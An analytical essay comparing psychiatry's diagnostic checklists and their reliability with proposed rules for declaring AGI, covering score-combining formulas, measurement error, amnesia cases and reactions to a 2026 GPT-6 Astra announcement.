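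Some of the fall comes from what the trials measured. The DSM-III trials reported a single figure for all mood disorders, and it is easier for two doctors to agree that a patient has some mood disorder than to agree on which one. But the drop for schizophrenia is hard to explain this way. The standard for success also changed. In 1974, Robert Spitzer, who later led the work on DSM-III, and the statistician Joseph Fleiss called only kappas above 0.7 satisfactory. The DSM-5 team called anything from 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Even by that standard, the result for depression was only "questionable", according to *The Evolution of the Classification of Psychiatric Disorders*.

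A fixed interview script helps with some disorders and not others. In *Test-retest reliability of the computer-assisted DIA-X-5 interview for mental disorders*, trained interviewers questioned 60 people twice, about nine days apart, without knowing the earlier result. Kappa was 0.90 for post-traumatic stress disorder and 0.30 for social anxiety disorder.

In 2025, Boberg and colleagues ran a much larger test of everyday diagnosis. They gave 1,038 doctors in 19 countries one or two of nine written cases each and had them choose from 30 diagnoses in ICD-10, the World Health Organization's manual. Two doctors reading the same case agreed about 55% of the time. Chance would have produced 13% agreement, which puts the result at 0.48 on a scale like kappa's. Psychiatrists did not do significantly better than trainees, and long experience made no significant difference.

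For the bipolar case, 94% of doctors gave the expected diagnosis, but for one of the schizophrenia cases, 41% diagnosed obsessive-compulsive disorder and 37% schizophrenia. Many doctors seem to have focused on the patient's obsessions and given too little weight to signs of psychosis, which take priority under ICD-10.

Nobody told these doctors to go through the criteria item by item, so the survey is weak evidence about the criteria. It is better evidence that publishing criteria does not ensure that people use them. The figures support the claim that explicit criteria can produce good agreement in some studies and for some disorders. This is more modest than the common view, which Montero-Espinoza repeats, that the DSM solved the problem of reliability and left validity unsolved.

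### Counting the ways to meet a rule

The DSM's rule for depression requires at least five of nine symptoms, including at least one of the two core symptoms, low mood and loss of interest or pleasure. There are 256 ways to have five or more of the nine symptoms, but the rule excludes those with neither core symptom.

| Symptoms present | Combinations | With neither core symptom | Meeting the rule |
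|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 126 | 21 | 105 |
| 6 | 84 | 7 | 77 |
| 7 | 36 | 1 | 35 |
| 8 | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **256** | **29** | **227** |

The core requirement removes only 29 combinations, and two patients with the diagnosis can still share just one symptom. For example, one could have low mood, loss of interest, weight loss, insomnia and restlessness, while the other has low mood, tiredness, guilt, poor concentration and thoughts of death.

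Other published counts are far larger because they divide the symptoms more finely. A patient can meet the weight criterion by losing or gaining weight, the sleep criterion by sleeping too little or too much, and the movement criterion by being agitated or slowed down. Counting each direction separately raises the total from 227 to 945. Other criteria combine several complaints, such as poor concentration and indecisiveness. Dalgleish, Black and colleagues (2020), in *Transdiagnostic Approaches to Mental Health Problems*, cite a count of 16,400 profiles that also separates these complaints. The diagnostic rule is the same in every case, so the number of profiles reflects the counting method as much as it reflects depression.

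The rule for post-traumatic stress disorder has a different structure. Besides having experienced a trauma, a patient needs symptoms from each of four clusters:

| Cluster | Requirement | Ways to meet it |
|---|---|---|
| Reliving the event | At least 1 of 5 | 31 |
| Avoidance | At least 1 of 2 | 3 |
| Negative thoughts and mood | At least 2 of 7 | 120 |
| Heightened arousal | At least 2 of 6 | 57 |

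Multiplying the last column gives 636,120 combinations. Patients must meet every cluster (the rule is conjunctive between clusters) but can do so with different symptoms (it is polythetic within them). Lynch (2020), in *Stellate ganglion block treats posttraumatic stress*, credits the count to Galatzer-Levy and Bryant and adds that more than 100,000 further combinations include at least one symptom from every cluster but still fall short of the diagnosis. Panic disorder has 23,442 qualifying combinations.

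Some possible combinations of symptoms may never occur in practice, so researchers have also looked at real patients. Dalgleish and colleagues report an analysis of 3,703 patients in STAR*D, a large American trial of depression treatments. These patients had 1,030 different symptom profiles. Only 67 patients, fewer than 2% of the sample, had the most common one, and 501 profiles occurred in only one patient each.

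This is a lot of variety, but those 501 people account for about half of the profiles and only one patient in seven. Any long list of symptoms will also produce many rare combinations, even for an illness with one known cause. People with influenza, for example, do not all have the same mixture of fever, cough, headache and aching muscles. Variety is a bigger problem if patients with different profiles need different treatment and the diagnosis hides this.

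A checklist can also miss people who have severe symptoms. *Poor Separation of Clinical Symptom Profiles by DSM-5 Disorder Criteria* (Newson, Pastukh and Thiagarajan, 2021) analysed an online questionnaire in which 107,349 adults rated 47 aspects of their mental health. Among people with five or more severe symptoms, 58.7% did not meet the criteria for any of ten common disorders. People who met the criteria for at least one had 20 severe symptoms on average, although none of the ten disorders required more than six.

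The five symptoms behind the 58.7% figure could be any of the 47, scattered across several disorders, so the figure does not mean that most people with five symptoms of depression failed the depression rule. The participants chose to take the questionnaire, nobody interviewed them, and the researchers had to translate the DSM's criteria into their own items. Their depression rule left out sleep and required five of eight symptoms. The study gives a rough idea of how many people have serious problems that meet no disorder's criteria, but it cannot show how many of them a psychiatrist would have left undiagnosed.

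Newson and colleagues also compared pairs of people. Two people picked at random from everyone with at least one disorder differed on about 40% of the 47 items. Two people with the same disorder differed on 38% to 45%, depending on the disorder. By this measure, people who shared a diagnosis differed in their symptoms about as much as people picked at random from the whole group. The measure is harsh, though, because it counts many items that have nothing to do with a given diagnosis, and because severe and mild cases of the same disorder can differ on many items.

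### Whether five symptoms marks a natural break

If depression were a distinct state, something should change between four symptoms and five. Spitzer explained the five-symptom cut-off by saying, "4 seemed like not enough and 6 seemed like too much." The psychiatrist Awais Aftab quotes him in Psychiatry at the Margins' *Examining APA’s Proposed Redesign of the DSM* (2026).

Kenneth Kendler and Charles Gardner tested the cut-off in 1998 with data from a registry of twins in Virginia. *A Descriptive Analysis of Minor Depression* summarises their finding that people with five or more symptoms were no more likely to be depressed a year later than people with three or four. The cut-off did badly in the kind of follow-up study that Robins and Guze had in mind. The result suggests that a patient with four symptoms may need as much attention as one with five, although the number of symptoms may still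 be useful and other outcomes may show a difference.

Taxometric analysis looks for natural breaks more directly, using statistical methods designed to distinguish a real category from a continuous scale. Suppose the ill and the well are two distinct groups. Ill people have an 80% chance of showing each of two signs, well people have a 20% chance, and the signs are uncorrelated within each group. In a sample that is half ill and half well, the signs will be correlated, because anyone who shows one is probably ill and therefore likely to show the other.

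To look for a boundary between two groups, researchers can sort people by one sign, from mild to severe, and measure how strongly two other signs correlate at each point. The correlation should peak where the groups mix, but have no clear peak if severity is continuous. Dalgleish and colleagues conclude from this and other research that mental health problems lie on continuous scales, and that there is no compelling evidence that even one disorder is a distinct category. They acknowledge that some researchers still prefer categories or a mixture of categories and scales.

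A continuous scale can still have a sensible cut-off. Blood pressure has no natural break, but doctors can choose a treatment threshold by comparing the risk of heart disease with the downsides of treatment. Aftab complains that most DSM thresholds do not clearly optimise anything. He would like the manual to include the evidence for each threshold and note whether a different one would work better for another purpose.

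### What a diagnosis refers to

Steven Hyman, a former director of the US National Institute of Mental Health, warned in 2010 about reification, which means treating a label as if it named a distinct thing in nature. People easily make this mistake once a committee's checklist is in a manual. Researchers recruited patients by DSM diagnosis, as journals and funders expected, and then reported their results in DSM categories. Hyman called this an "epistemic prison". If the categories were wrong, research that started from them would be slow to reveal it.

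Overlap between diagnoses is one reason to suspect they are wrong. Montero-Espinoza reports that about 45% of people with one DSM diagnosis meet the criteria for another. Some people have two illnesses, but the DSM also lists insomnia and loss of pleasure under several disorders, so one problem can count towards two diagnoses.

The psychiatrists Robert Kendell and Assen Jablensky argued in 2003 that a diagnosis is valid only if researchers have found a natural boundary around it or a mechanism that sets it apart, and that most psychiatric diagnoses do not pass this test. A checklist diagnosis can still be useful if it tells a doctor something about the patient's likely future or response to treatment. Usefulness depends on the purpose, so a definition of schizophrenia that helps a doctor plan care may be a poor way to choose patients for a genetic study.

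There are at least three accounts of why the signs of a syndrome go together. The traditional medical account is that they share a cause, as when a virus produces both a fever and a cough. Doctors who think this way expect that research will eventually find the cause and that a test will then replace the checklist.

The philosopher Richard Boyd proposed another account while trying to explain biological species. He argued that some natural kinds are clusters of properties that various mechanisms tend to keep together. No single property is essential, and some cases are borderline. If depression is such a kind, a polythetic rule describes it fairly well, and nobody should expect a sharp boundary.

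Network theorists, including the psychologist Denny Borsboom, suggest that symptoms cause one another. A person who sleeps badly becomes tired, cannot concentrate, falls behind at work, worries about it and sleeps even worse. The illness may consist of the symptoms and the links between them, with no hidden illness behind them. A checklist that gives every symptom one point would then count a symptom that sets off several others the same as one that affects nothing else, even though the first matters more.

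All three accounts predict that symptoms will be correlated, so correlations alone cannot decide between them, but experiments can help. If doctors treat only a patient's insomnia and the low mood lifts too, that is some evidence that the insomnia was helping to cause the low mood.

### Dimensions instead of diagnoses

The Hierarchical Taxonomy of Psychopathology (HiTOP) is the best-known attempt to replace diagnoses with scores. More than 70 researchers have worked on it, using data from over 100,000 people. Individual symptoms are at the bottom of the hierarchy. Symptoms that tend to occur together form narrow dimensions, and these combine into broader ones, such as "internalizing" problems, which include anxiety and low mood. A single general factor at the top reflects how many mental health problems of all kinds a person has.

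A patient whom the DSM would diagnose separately with depression and anxiety might instead have one high internalizing score. A patient with four symptoms of depression would score slightly below one with five, instead of falling on the other side of a diagnostic threshold. Dalgleish and colleagues report that dimensional scores also seem more reliable than diagnoses, between raters and over time. This makes sense because a small disagreement about severity changes a score only slightly but can reverse a diagnosis.

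Psychiatry's general factor comes from the same kind of statistics as the one in AI benchmarks, and is no better evidence of a single cause.

The National Institute of Mental Health's Research Domain Criteria (RDoC) framework starts with functions such as working memory, rather than with symptoms as HiTOP does. Cuthbert (2020), in *The role of RDoC in future classification of mental disorders*, describes it as a research framework whose dimensions combine measures of behaviour and of the brain. Researchers can study one function across patients with many different diagnoses, so their work isn't confined by diagnostic categories, the problem Hyman described.

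Nemeroff and Weinberger doubt that this will lead to better treatment. People with attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) and people with psychosis can show similar abnormalities in the brain's frontal lobes. Stimulants help many patients with ADHD but tend to make psychosis worse. A doctor who knew only a patient's score for frontal lobe function might prescribe a stimulant to someone with psychosis.

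Scores also depend on which scale is used. Dalgleish and colleagues report that seven common depression scales cover 52 different symptoms, of which only 12% appear on all seven scales and 40% appear on just one. Even a single symptom can be measured inconsistently. Montero-Espinoza found that the same person could count as having anhedonia, or loss of pleasure, on one scale and not on another. The designers of one scale had tried to exclude the kind of anhedonia that comes with depression. Replacing diagnoses with profiles therefore removes the dispute over the cut-off, but people can still disagree about what each score measures.

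### Why doctors still use categories

A doctor can use ten scores to describe a patient but must still decide whether to prescribe lithium. Aftab quotes the committee planning the next DSM on this point: "Clinical decision-making involves categorical choices among a set of finite options."

Nemeroff and Weinberger point out that lithium works extremely well for many people with bipolar disorder but is not an effective treatment for psychosis. Clozapine is especially effective for schizophrenia but not for autism, ADHD or post-traumatic stress disorder. These differences would be surprising if the diagnostic categories were arbitrary. Dalgleish and colleagues reply that most treatments are not so specific. Common antidepressants and cognitive behavioural therapy help people with a wide range of diagnoses.

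The two observations are true of different treatments, so the case for categories is stronger for bipolar disorder than for separating depression from anxiety. The committee's argument is weaker than it looks, because different yes-or-no decisions can use different cut-offs. A doctor could offer therapy for mild symptoms and reserve a drug with serious side effects for more severe ones.

The American Psychiatric Association's latest plans are a compromise. The American Psychiatric Association's *APA Releases Roadmap for the Future of the DSM* (2026) proposes a four-part assessment:

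- **Context:** the patient's circumstances, daily functioning and quality of life.
- **Biology:** biomarkers, which are measurable physical signs such as results from blood tests or brain scans, once there are reliable ones.
- **Diagnosis:** a broad category such as psychosis, or a specific disorder if the doctor knows enough, with a rating of severity.
- **Features common to many disorders:** problems such as anxiety, even if they don't amount to a separate diagnosis.

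This plan would keep the diagnosis and add something like a profile of the patient. One example in the planning papers is a patient with prolonged grief disorder, post-traumatic stress disorder and alcohol use disorder. The doctor would record all three disorders and their severity, along with the patient's low income, childhood abuse, irritable bowel syndrome, brain-scan result and general anxiety.

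The committee also wants to discourage people from treating diagnostic categories as things that exist in nature. *Initial Strategy for the Future of DSM* (2026), its main planning paper, suggests that dimensions running across several diagnoses would remind people that the categories are not final. It says critics have a point about validity but that no alternative is ready to adopt. The committee proposes updating the manual about once a year and renaming it the Diagnostic and Scientific Manual. In May, Psychiatric News' *Four Sessions Will Focus on the DSM in Progress* (2026) treated the new name as settled.

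The association has set no strict timetable, according to WBHM's *It’s the foundation of psychiatric diagnosis*. Psychiatrists were still using DSM-5-TR, the 2022 revision, in October 2026, when *Should Postpartum Psychosis Be Included in the DSM?* (Mirhom, 2026) proposed an addition to the next edition. Psychiatric Times' *Future DSM Plans Overlook Core Problem of Validity* (2026) argues that the redesign's new structure, biomarkers and context will not establish whether the diagnoses are real. It calls for checking each diagnosis against symptoms, genetics, long-term course and biological markers, much as Robins and Guze proposed in 1970.

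### How far the comparison with AI carries

Psychiatry's most useful evidence about its checklists comes from following patients. Kendler and Gardner could test the five-symptom rule because many people fell on either side of it, and a year later they could see who was depressed. Nobody can test a cut-off for AGI this way because there is no group of systems that everyone accepts as generally capable, and therefore no record of how such systems turned out.

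The available systems are also a poor sample. STAR*D had 3,703 separate patients. Researchers can collect scores for hundreds of AI models, but these are closely related, so two abilities might occur together in every current model and stop doing so once somebody tries a new method. Researchers could still do a weaker kind of follow-up. They could give several months of unfamiliar work to systems that narrowly pass a checklist and systems that narrowly fail it, and see whether the two groups' results differ.

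Some patients exaggerate or hide symptoms when money or freedom is at stake, and doctors know to look for this. An AI developer can also prepare a system far more thoroughly than a patient can prepare for an interview, by training it for every item on a published list. A checklist is mainly meant to indicate abilities beyond the ones it lists, and a good result is weaker evidence of those abilities after such training. Keeping the tasks private would not fully solve this, because the general headings have to be public for people to understand the verdict.

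AI evaluators have some advantages over psychiatrists. A patient may feel better by the second interview or remember the first one, but testers can run the same version of a model hundreds of times from the same starting point and measure how much its answers vary. They can also remove a tool or a memory system and see which abilities disappear, which would help show whether several abilities have a common cause or support one another. Where people have to judge the results, as under Hendrycks and colleagues' framework, judges may disagree just as psychiatrists did. Several judges could grade the same outputs independently and publish their agreement, measured by kappa, before anyone relies on the verdict.

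Another reason the rule for depression transfers badly to AGI is that breadth is part of AGI's definition. A psychiatrist treats symptoms as evidence of an illness, so a patient who sleeps well can still be depressed. A missing ability, however, makes a machine less general. Having five abilities out of nine might be good evidence that a machine is capable, but not that it is general.

The rule for post-traumatic stress disorder is a better model because it requires symptoms from every cluster but allows them to vary within each. A similar rule for AI could require a system to reach a human standard in every broad domain, but not to master every narrow ability within it. A system that could not form long-term memories would fail even if it were excellent at mathematics, while one with a poor sense of rhythm could still pass if it understood speech and other sounds well enough.

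## How domain scores are combined and how errors add up

The rule used to combine domain scores changes the verdict for real systems as well as hypothetical ones. Under the framework of Hendrycks and colleagues, GPT-5's ten domain scores were 100%, 100%, 90%, 70%, 60%, 40%, 40%, 40%, 30% and, for long-term memory storage, 0%.

The average of these scores is 57% and the minimum is 0%. If the rule counts passes instead, the result depends on the pass mark:

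| Pass mark | Domains at or above it |
|---|---|
| 30% | 9 |
| 40% | 8 |
| 50% | 5 |
| 75% | 3 |
| 100% | 2 |

Under an eight-of-ten rule, like the one in Marcus and Brundage's bet, GPT-5 would pass if the mark for each domain were 40%. Three of its scores are exactly 40%, so a mark of 41% would leave it passing only five domains.

A total can also hide large differences between systems. A system that scored 57% in every domain would have the same total as GPT-5 but would be much worse at mathematics and much better at remembering last week's meeting. Reynolds (2026) concludes in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose* that whoever publishes a result should keep as much detail as later claims will need.

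### Between the average and the minimum

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that general intelligence requires adequate ability in every essential domain, and that an average can hide complete failure in one of them. The alternative is a family of formulas called the generalized mean. For *n* domain scores, it is

M<sub>p</sub> = ((s<sub>1</sub><sup>p</sup> + s<sub>2</sub><sup>p</sup> + … + s<sub>n</sub><sup>p</sup>) ÷ n)<sup>1/p</sup>

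To use it, one raises each score to the power *p*, takes the average, and then reverses the power. The exponent *p* controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses:

- **p = 1** gives the ordinary average.
- **p = 0** gives the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of all the scores multiplied together. The formula itself breaks down here, so mathematicians use the value it approaches as *p* gets close to zero.
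- **p = −1** gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/s for every score.
- **As p falls towards minus infinity**, the result approaches the lowest score.

A system that scores 90 in one domain and 10 in another has an ordinary average of 50, a geometric mean of 30, a harmonic mean of 18 and a minimum of 10. A system that scores 50 in both domains gets 50 on all four measures.

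Fourati proposes a coherence score that averages M<sub>p</sub> over all values of *p* from −1 to 1. GPT-5 gets 24% and GPT-4 gets 7%, compared with ordinary averages of 58% and 27%. These figures use an earlier version of the results. The later version, which puts GPT-5's ordinary average at 57%, gives it a coherence score of about 23%.

The choice of exponent can change which of two systems ranks higher. Fourati also lists the scores of several models on 17 benchmarks, taken from a Google report on Gemini 3 Pro. OpenAI's GPT-5.1 has a slightly higher average than Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, 58.2% against 56.5%. But its geometric mean is lower, 40% against 42%, mainly because it scored 3.5% on a test of understanding computer screens, while Claude scored 36.2%. Gemini 3 Pro leads on both measures.

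As further support, Fourati notes that GPT-5's coherence score is closer to its ARC-AGI-2 results than its average is. Two versions of the model scored about 10% and 18% on that benchmark. This is weak evidence, because a benchmark percentage depends on how hard the designers made the puzzles, so there is no reason to expect it to equal a score from ten human-based domains. The coherence score also depends heavily on a technical choice about zeros.

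### What replaces a zero

If any score is zero, the product of all the scores is zero, and so is the geometric mean. GPT-5 would get 0% however well it did in the other nine domains. To prevent this, Fourati replaces each zero with a floor of one millionth, which can represent the smallest competence a test could detect. The size of this floor makes a big difference:

| Floor | GPT-5's geometric mean | GPT-4's geometric mean |
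|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% |
| One millionth | 15% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 39% | 9% |
| 5% | 45% | 18% |

GPT-5 scores about 66 times as high as GPT-4 with a floor of one millionth, but about four times as high with a floor of 1%. Raising the floor helps GPT-4 more because it has four zeros and GPT-5 has one. A floor of 1% would also raise GPT-5's coherence score from about 23% to about 36%, which is no longer close to its ARC-AGI-2 results.

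Even the scale used for the scores affects the result. Fourati writes the formula for scores from 0 to 100, but the reported geometric mean of 16% for GPT-5 is consistent with a floor of one millionth on a scale from 0 to 1. The same floor on a scale from 0 to 100 would give about 10%.

One millionth is a strange value for the smallest detectable competence, because testers would need millions of questions to show that a system's ability was that low. A system that fails all 100 questions on a test may still have a true success rate of up to about 3%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A floor of a few per cent is closer to what real tests can establish, and with a floor of 3%, GPT-5's geometric mean is 43%.

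*From Checklists to Clusters* (Reynolds, 2025) also uses a geometric mean, but to measure whether a system's abilities last. Its index combines three scores: whether the pattern of strengths and weaknesses survives a change in test conditions, whether the system retains what it has been taught, and whether it corrects its errors over several attempts. A system with scores of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 gets 0.54, although their average is 0.67. Reynolds sets a floor of one millionth on each score so that random error in one measurement cannot reduce the whole index to zero, but this floor is too low to give much protection. If random error turned the 0.2 into zero, the index would fall to 0.01, whereas a floor of one hundredth would keep it at 0.20.

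A strict rule does reward developers for fixing the worst weakness. Raising GPT-5's memory storage score from 0 to 30 adds three points to its average, and so does raising its speed score from 30 to 60. But with Fourati's floor, the memory improvement raises the geometric mean from 15% to 54%, while the speed improvement raises it only to 16%. This is an advantage if memory is what holds the system back. However, most of the increase would come from raising memory from 0 to 1, which would bring the geometric mean to 39%.

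Fourati extends the strict approach by applying geometric means to the narrow abilities inside each domain. GPT-5's reasoning score falls from 70% to 19% because it scored zero on a card-sorting test worth one of the ten points. Its auditory score falls from 60% to nearly zero because it scored zero on speech sounds, rhythm and music, despite full marks for recognising speech. Fourati concludes that even the coherence score of 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. That follows only if every narrow ability is essential, and almost anyone would score zero on something if testers divided human ability finely enough. Fourati's case for strictness is about faculties such as reasoning and memory, and it is much less convincing for keeping a beat.

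### Who decides the weights

The ten domains come from a theory of human intelligence that is older than the dispute over AGI, so nobody chose them to help or hurt a particular model. The weights are newer than the theory, and *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* distinguishes the theory's independent origin from later decisions about how to adapt the tests, weight them and certify the results.

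Reynolds objects to giving every domain a 10% weight, and proposes basing the weights on how closely each ability tracks general intelligence in people, then adjusting for which abilities others depend on. One illustrative set gives 14% to reasoning, 13% each to knowledge and mathematics, 12% each to working memory and to reading and writing, 8% each to vision and hearing, 7% each to memory storage and retrieval, and 6% to speed. GPT-5 would score 64% with these weights.

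This result is in tension with Reynolds's argument. Reynolds thinks that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but that a system that cannot store anything new lacks something essential to intelligence. Yet the illustrative weights reduce memory storage from 10% to 7%, so GPT-5 loses fewer points than before for being unable to store new memories. In any weighted average, complete failure in one domain lowers the total by no more than that domain's weight. Someone who thinks an ability is indispensable needs to require a minimum score in it, because a larger weight only increases the deduction for failure.

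Weights can also decide in advance what kind of system is able to do well. Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, present a framework for judging whether an AI system is a plausible model of human cognition. They apply it to Centaur, a language model whose developers trained it on more than ten million decisions from psychological experiments. One part of the framework, the generality score, covers five domains:

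| Domain | Centaur's score | Weight in LAPITHS | Equal weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantitative knowledge | 1 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Fluid reasoning | 1 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Visual processing | 0 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Language and verbal knowledge | 1 | 12.5% | 20% |
| Sensory and motor abilities | 0 | 50% | 20% |
| **Total** | | **0.37** | **0.60** |

Da Pelo and colleagues give half the weight to sensory and motor abilities because they consider the body central to human cognition. A system without a body can therefore score at most 0.5. This weighting may be reasonable for a model of the human mind, but it would be a poor choice for declaring AGI under the usual definitions, which cover only cognitive tasks. Without the sensory and motor domain, Centaur would score 0.75.

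Da Pelo and colleagues test some of their other weights by raising and lowering them by 30%, and Centaur's overall plausibility score of 0.42 stays between 0.32 and 0.51. This is good practice, but they do not vary the half-and-half split inside the generality score. Equal weights there would raise the overall score to about 0.48. The test covers only the weights it varies, and 30% is a small change when other people might reasonably set a weight to zero.

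### When each judgment can be wrong

All these rules assume that the domain scores are right. Suppose instead that testers judge each domain correctly 95% of the time, whether or not the system meets the standard, and that errors in different domains are independent.

A system that meets the standard in all ten domains will pass the test for any one of them 95% of the time. If it must pass all ten tests, its chance of success is 0.95<sup>10</sup>, or 60%. If it must pass at least eight, its chance rises to 99%, the sum of its chances of passing exactly ten (59.9%), nine (31.5%) and eight (7.5%).

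The table adds systems that fall short in some domains. For the single test, it assumes that someone picks one domain at random.

| Domains truly met | Passes a single test | Passes eight of ten | Passes all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 95% | 99% | 60% |
| 9 | 86% | 93% | 3% |
| 8 | 77% | 69% | 0.2% |
| 7 | 68% | 10% | Less than 0.01% |

A system that meets only seven domains should fail the eight-of-ten rule, but it passes about one time in ten. When it does, it has usually passed all seven domains it meets (a 70% chance) and falsely passed at least one of the other three (14%). Under the all-ten rule, it would need false passes in all three, which almost never happens.

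A conjunctive rule therefore makes a false declaration of AGI very unlikely, but it wrongly rejects 40% of fully qualified systems. A polythetic rule rarely rejects a fully qualified system but makes more mistakes near its cut-off. For example, a system that meets the standard in exactly eight domains should pass the eight-of-ten rule, but it fails 31% of the time.

Repeated testing can reduce both kinds of error. If testers judged each domain three times independently and took the majority verdict, that verdict would be right 99.3% of the time. A fully qualified system would then pass the all-ten rule 93% of the time, and a system that lacked one domain would pass less than 1% of the time.

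Assuming 95% accuracy everywhere is too simple, because mistakes are most common near a pass mark, as courts have found with IQ scores. If a system's true score is 80 in each of ten domains, and the tests have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of five points, it will pass a mark of 75 in each domain 84% of the time but in all ten only 18% of the time. Its lowest measured score will typically be about 72, so using the lowest score as the overall score makes a balanced system look worse than it is. Averaging the scores mostly cancels out the errors, reducing the standard deviation to 1.6 points, so the system would average above 75 more than 99% of the time.

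A conjunctive rule can still be useful when tests are imperfect. If the pass mark in each domain were 60 instead of 75, the same system would almost never fail by chance, and a system with a real score of 10 in some domain would still fail. Rule-makers who want to exclude severe weaknesses can set each minimum well below the level they expect from a good system.

### Errors with a shared cause

Mistakes in different domains will often have the same cause. The same software connects the model to every test, the same company may write all the questions, and one AI system may grade all the answers. Reynolds warns that seemingly independent evidence may not be independent if it comes from shared data or from models descended from one another.

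Suppose that in 5% of evaluations, questions from all ten domains leak into a model's training data and the model then appears to pass everything. If the testers make no other mistakes, a system that lacks three domains would pass the all-ten rule 5% of the time, compared with less than once in 10,000 evaluations when errors were independent. Adding more domains would give no further protection, because the leak affects them all.

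A shared fault can also make a conjunctive rule less likely to fail a qualified system. If faulty software makes a model fail every domain in 5% of evaluations, and the testers are otherwise right, a fully qualified system passes the all-ten rule 95% of the time, compared with 60% when errors are independent. Its pass rate under the eight-of-ten rule falls slightly, from 99% to 95%, because two permitted failures don't help when all ten domains fail together.

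Repeating the tests with the same leaked questions or faulty software would only reproduce the mistake. To find it, testers would need different questions, a different harness or a separate group of graders. GPT-6 Astra's two scores on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness alone can affect a result. If an evaluation used one harness for all ten domains, errors of that size could occur in many of them, and the results would still look like independent confirmations.

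### Whether general intelligence allows a severe weakness

The best argument for a strict rule is that abilities depend on one another. Reasoning uses working memory, and long projects require memory of previous days. Hendrycks and colleagues compare a mind to an engine whose weakest parts limit its power, and Fourati cites research linking extreme imbalance between people's abilities to impairment. If this is right, excellent mathematical ability cannot make up for missing memory, because the system cannot use that ability on anything that takes a month.

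People with amnesia are a counterexample. In 1953 surgeons removed parts of the brain of Henry Molaison, known as H.M., to treat his epilepsy. Afterwards he could not recognise the hospital staff or remember daily events. According to PBS, he never learned the name of Brenda Milner, who worked with him for three decades. Yet *Compensating for Language Deficits in Amnesia I* reports that his IQ was 116 at age 44 and 112 in his early seventies. The neuroscientist Suzanne Corkin, who studied him for decades, told PBS that he "behaved intelligently for his entire life".

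H.M. had built up his knowledge before the operation, but cases from early childhood make it less likely that his abilities depended on having once had a normal memory. *Imagining fictitious and future experiences* describes Jon, whose memory problems were noticeable by the age of five. He forgets television programmes he has just seen and has difficulty finding his way, but he attended a normal school and has an IQ of 114. *Slowly learned but not forgotten* describes three similar young people with early brain injuries who acquired normal intelligence, literacy and general knowledge. *Attenuated Boundary Extension Produces a Paradoxical Memory Advantage in Amnesic Patients* reports that seven adults with severe memory impairments had an average IQ of 105 and no problems in any other cognitive domain, so high scores are not confined to a few famous patients.

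These cases are a serious problem for the strictest formulas. Someone with full marks in nine domains and a zero for memory storage would have an arithmetic mean of 90%. With Fourati's floor, their geometric mean would be only 25%, which is lower than the score of a system that got 26% in every domain. It is hard to believe that such a system would be more generally intelligent than the person. A floor of 1% would give the person 63%, which is easier to accept.

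The comparison with GPT-5 has limits, however. H.M. still had some long-term memory. *A Case of Post-Traumatic Retrograde and Anterograde Loss of Autobiographical Memory* notes that he could learn new motor skills and formed a mental map of his house by walking from room to room each day. Jon learned enough at school to pass for well educated in conversation. GPT-5 also had more than one weakness, scoring 40% or less in five of the ten domains. The human cases are a good reason to excuse one severe gap in an otherwise strong profile, as an eight-of-ten rule does, but not much of a reason to excuse five.

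A normal IQ score also doesn't capture much of how amnesia affects a person's life. IQ tests take a few hours at most and are themselves compensatory, since the total combines several subtests and a high score on one can offset a low score on another. *Using recognition testing to support semantic learning in developmental amnesia* reports that children and adolescents with the condition cannot become as independent as their age and ambitions would suggest and depend heavily on relatives and teachers. An employer who wanted an assistant to manage a project alone would have good reason to care about such dependence, whatever the assistant's IQ.

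Much therefore depends on what people mean when they declare AGI. Chen and his co-authors, who said in a *Nature* commentary that AGI has arrived, ask whether a system has general intelligence at all. A summary by Erika Johnson of the University of California, San Diego, describes their evidence in three tiers: basic literacy and conversation, then expert work such as olympiad medals and PhD-level problems, then revolutionary scientific discoveries. Chen and his co-authors think leading language models already meet the first two. None of the tiers, as Johnson describes them, includes lasting memory, and H.M.'s case strongly supports leaving it out. Hendrycks and colleagues ask whether a system matches the versatility of a well-educated adult, and H.M., though intelligent, clearly did not after 1953.

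A rule for the second claim could require a high average and a modest minimum in every domain, much as the Metaculus question does for its subject tests. Averaging would keep random errors small, and the minimum would rule out systems that fail completely in one domain. Whoever sets the minimum for memory would have to decide whether to exclude someone like H.M. They probably should if employers are meant to conclude from the declaration that a system can work for months without a helper.

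## GPT-6 Astra judged under several definitions

In September 2026, two well-known executives said that AGI had arrived with OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Researchers and a consultancy then applied their own criteria to largely the same evidence and reached different conclusions.

### What people said

Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, was the first to comment, at a press briefing before the launch on 3 September. According to Siegler, he called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" but thought it "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". He described AGI as a "mission concept or spiritual concept" and did not formally declare that it had been reached, which would no longer have had any contractual effect. He went further in an interview quoted by the AGI Society, which runs a research conference and a journal: "For me personally, I do think we're there."

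OpenAI's official account was more careful and promoted benchmark results without mentioning AGI, according to The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026). Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently called AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term" on a podcast.

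It isn't clear which definition Brockman had in mind. The Next Web reports that he meant systems "generally smarter than humans". Franzen (2026), in *'Welcome to the AGI era'*, connects his remarks to OpenAI's charter, which defines AGI as systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. The AGI Society found no specific definition in his statement. A system could be smarter than most people and still be too unreliable to do most of their jobs, so whether GPT-6 Astra qualifies could depend on the definition.

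On 6 September Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, wrote that "AGI has arrived" and also gave no definition. OpenAI had trained Astra on Nvidia's chips, and Nvidia had invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February. This was Huang's third declaration of AGI, according to *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026). In March he had defined it as the ability to create a $1 billion company. Gil Luria, a technology analyst, told Roytburg that Astra could do this in theory, but that this would remain hypothetical until one person with an AI model, or an agent alone, built such a business.

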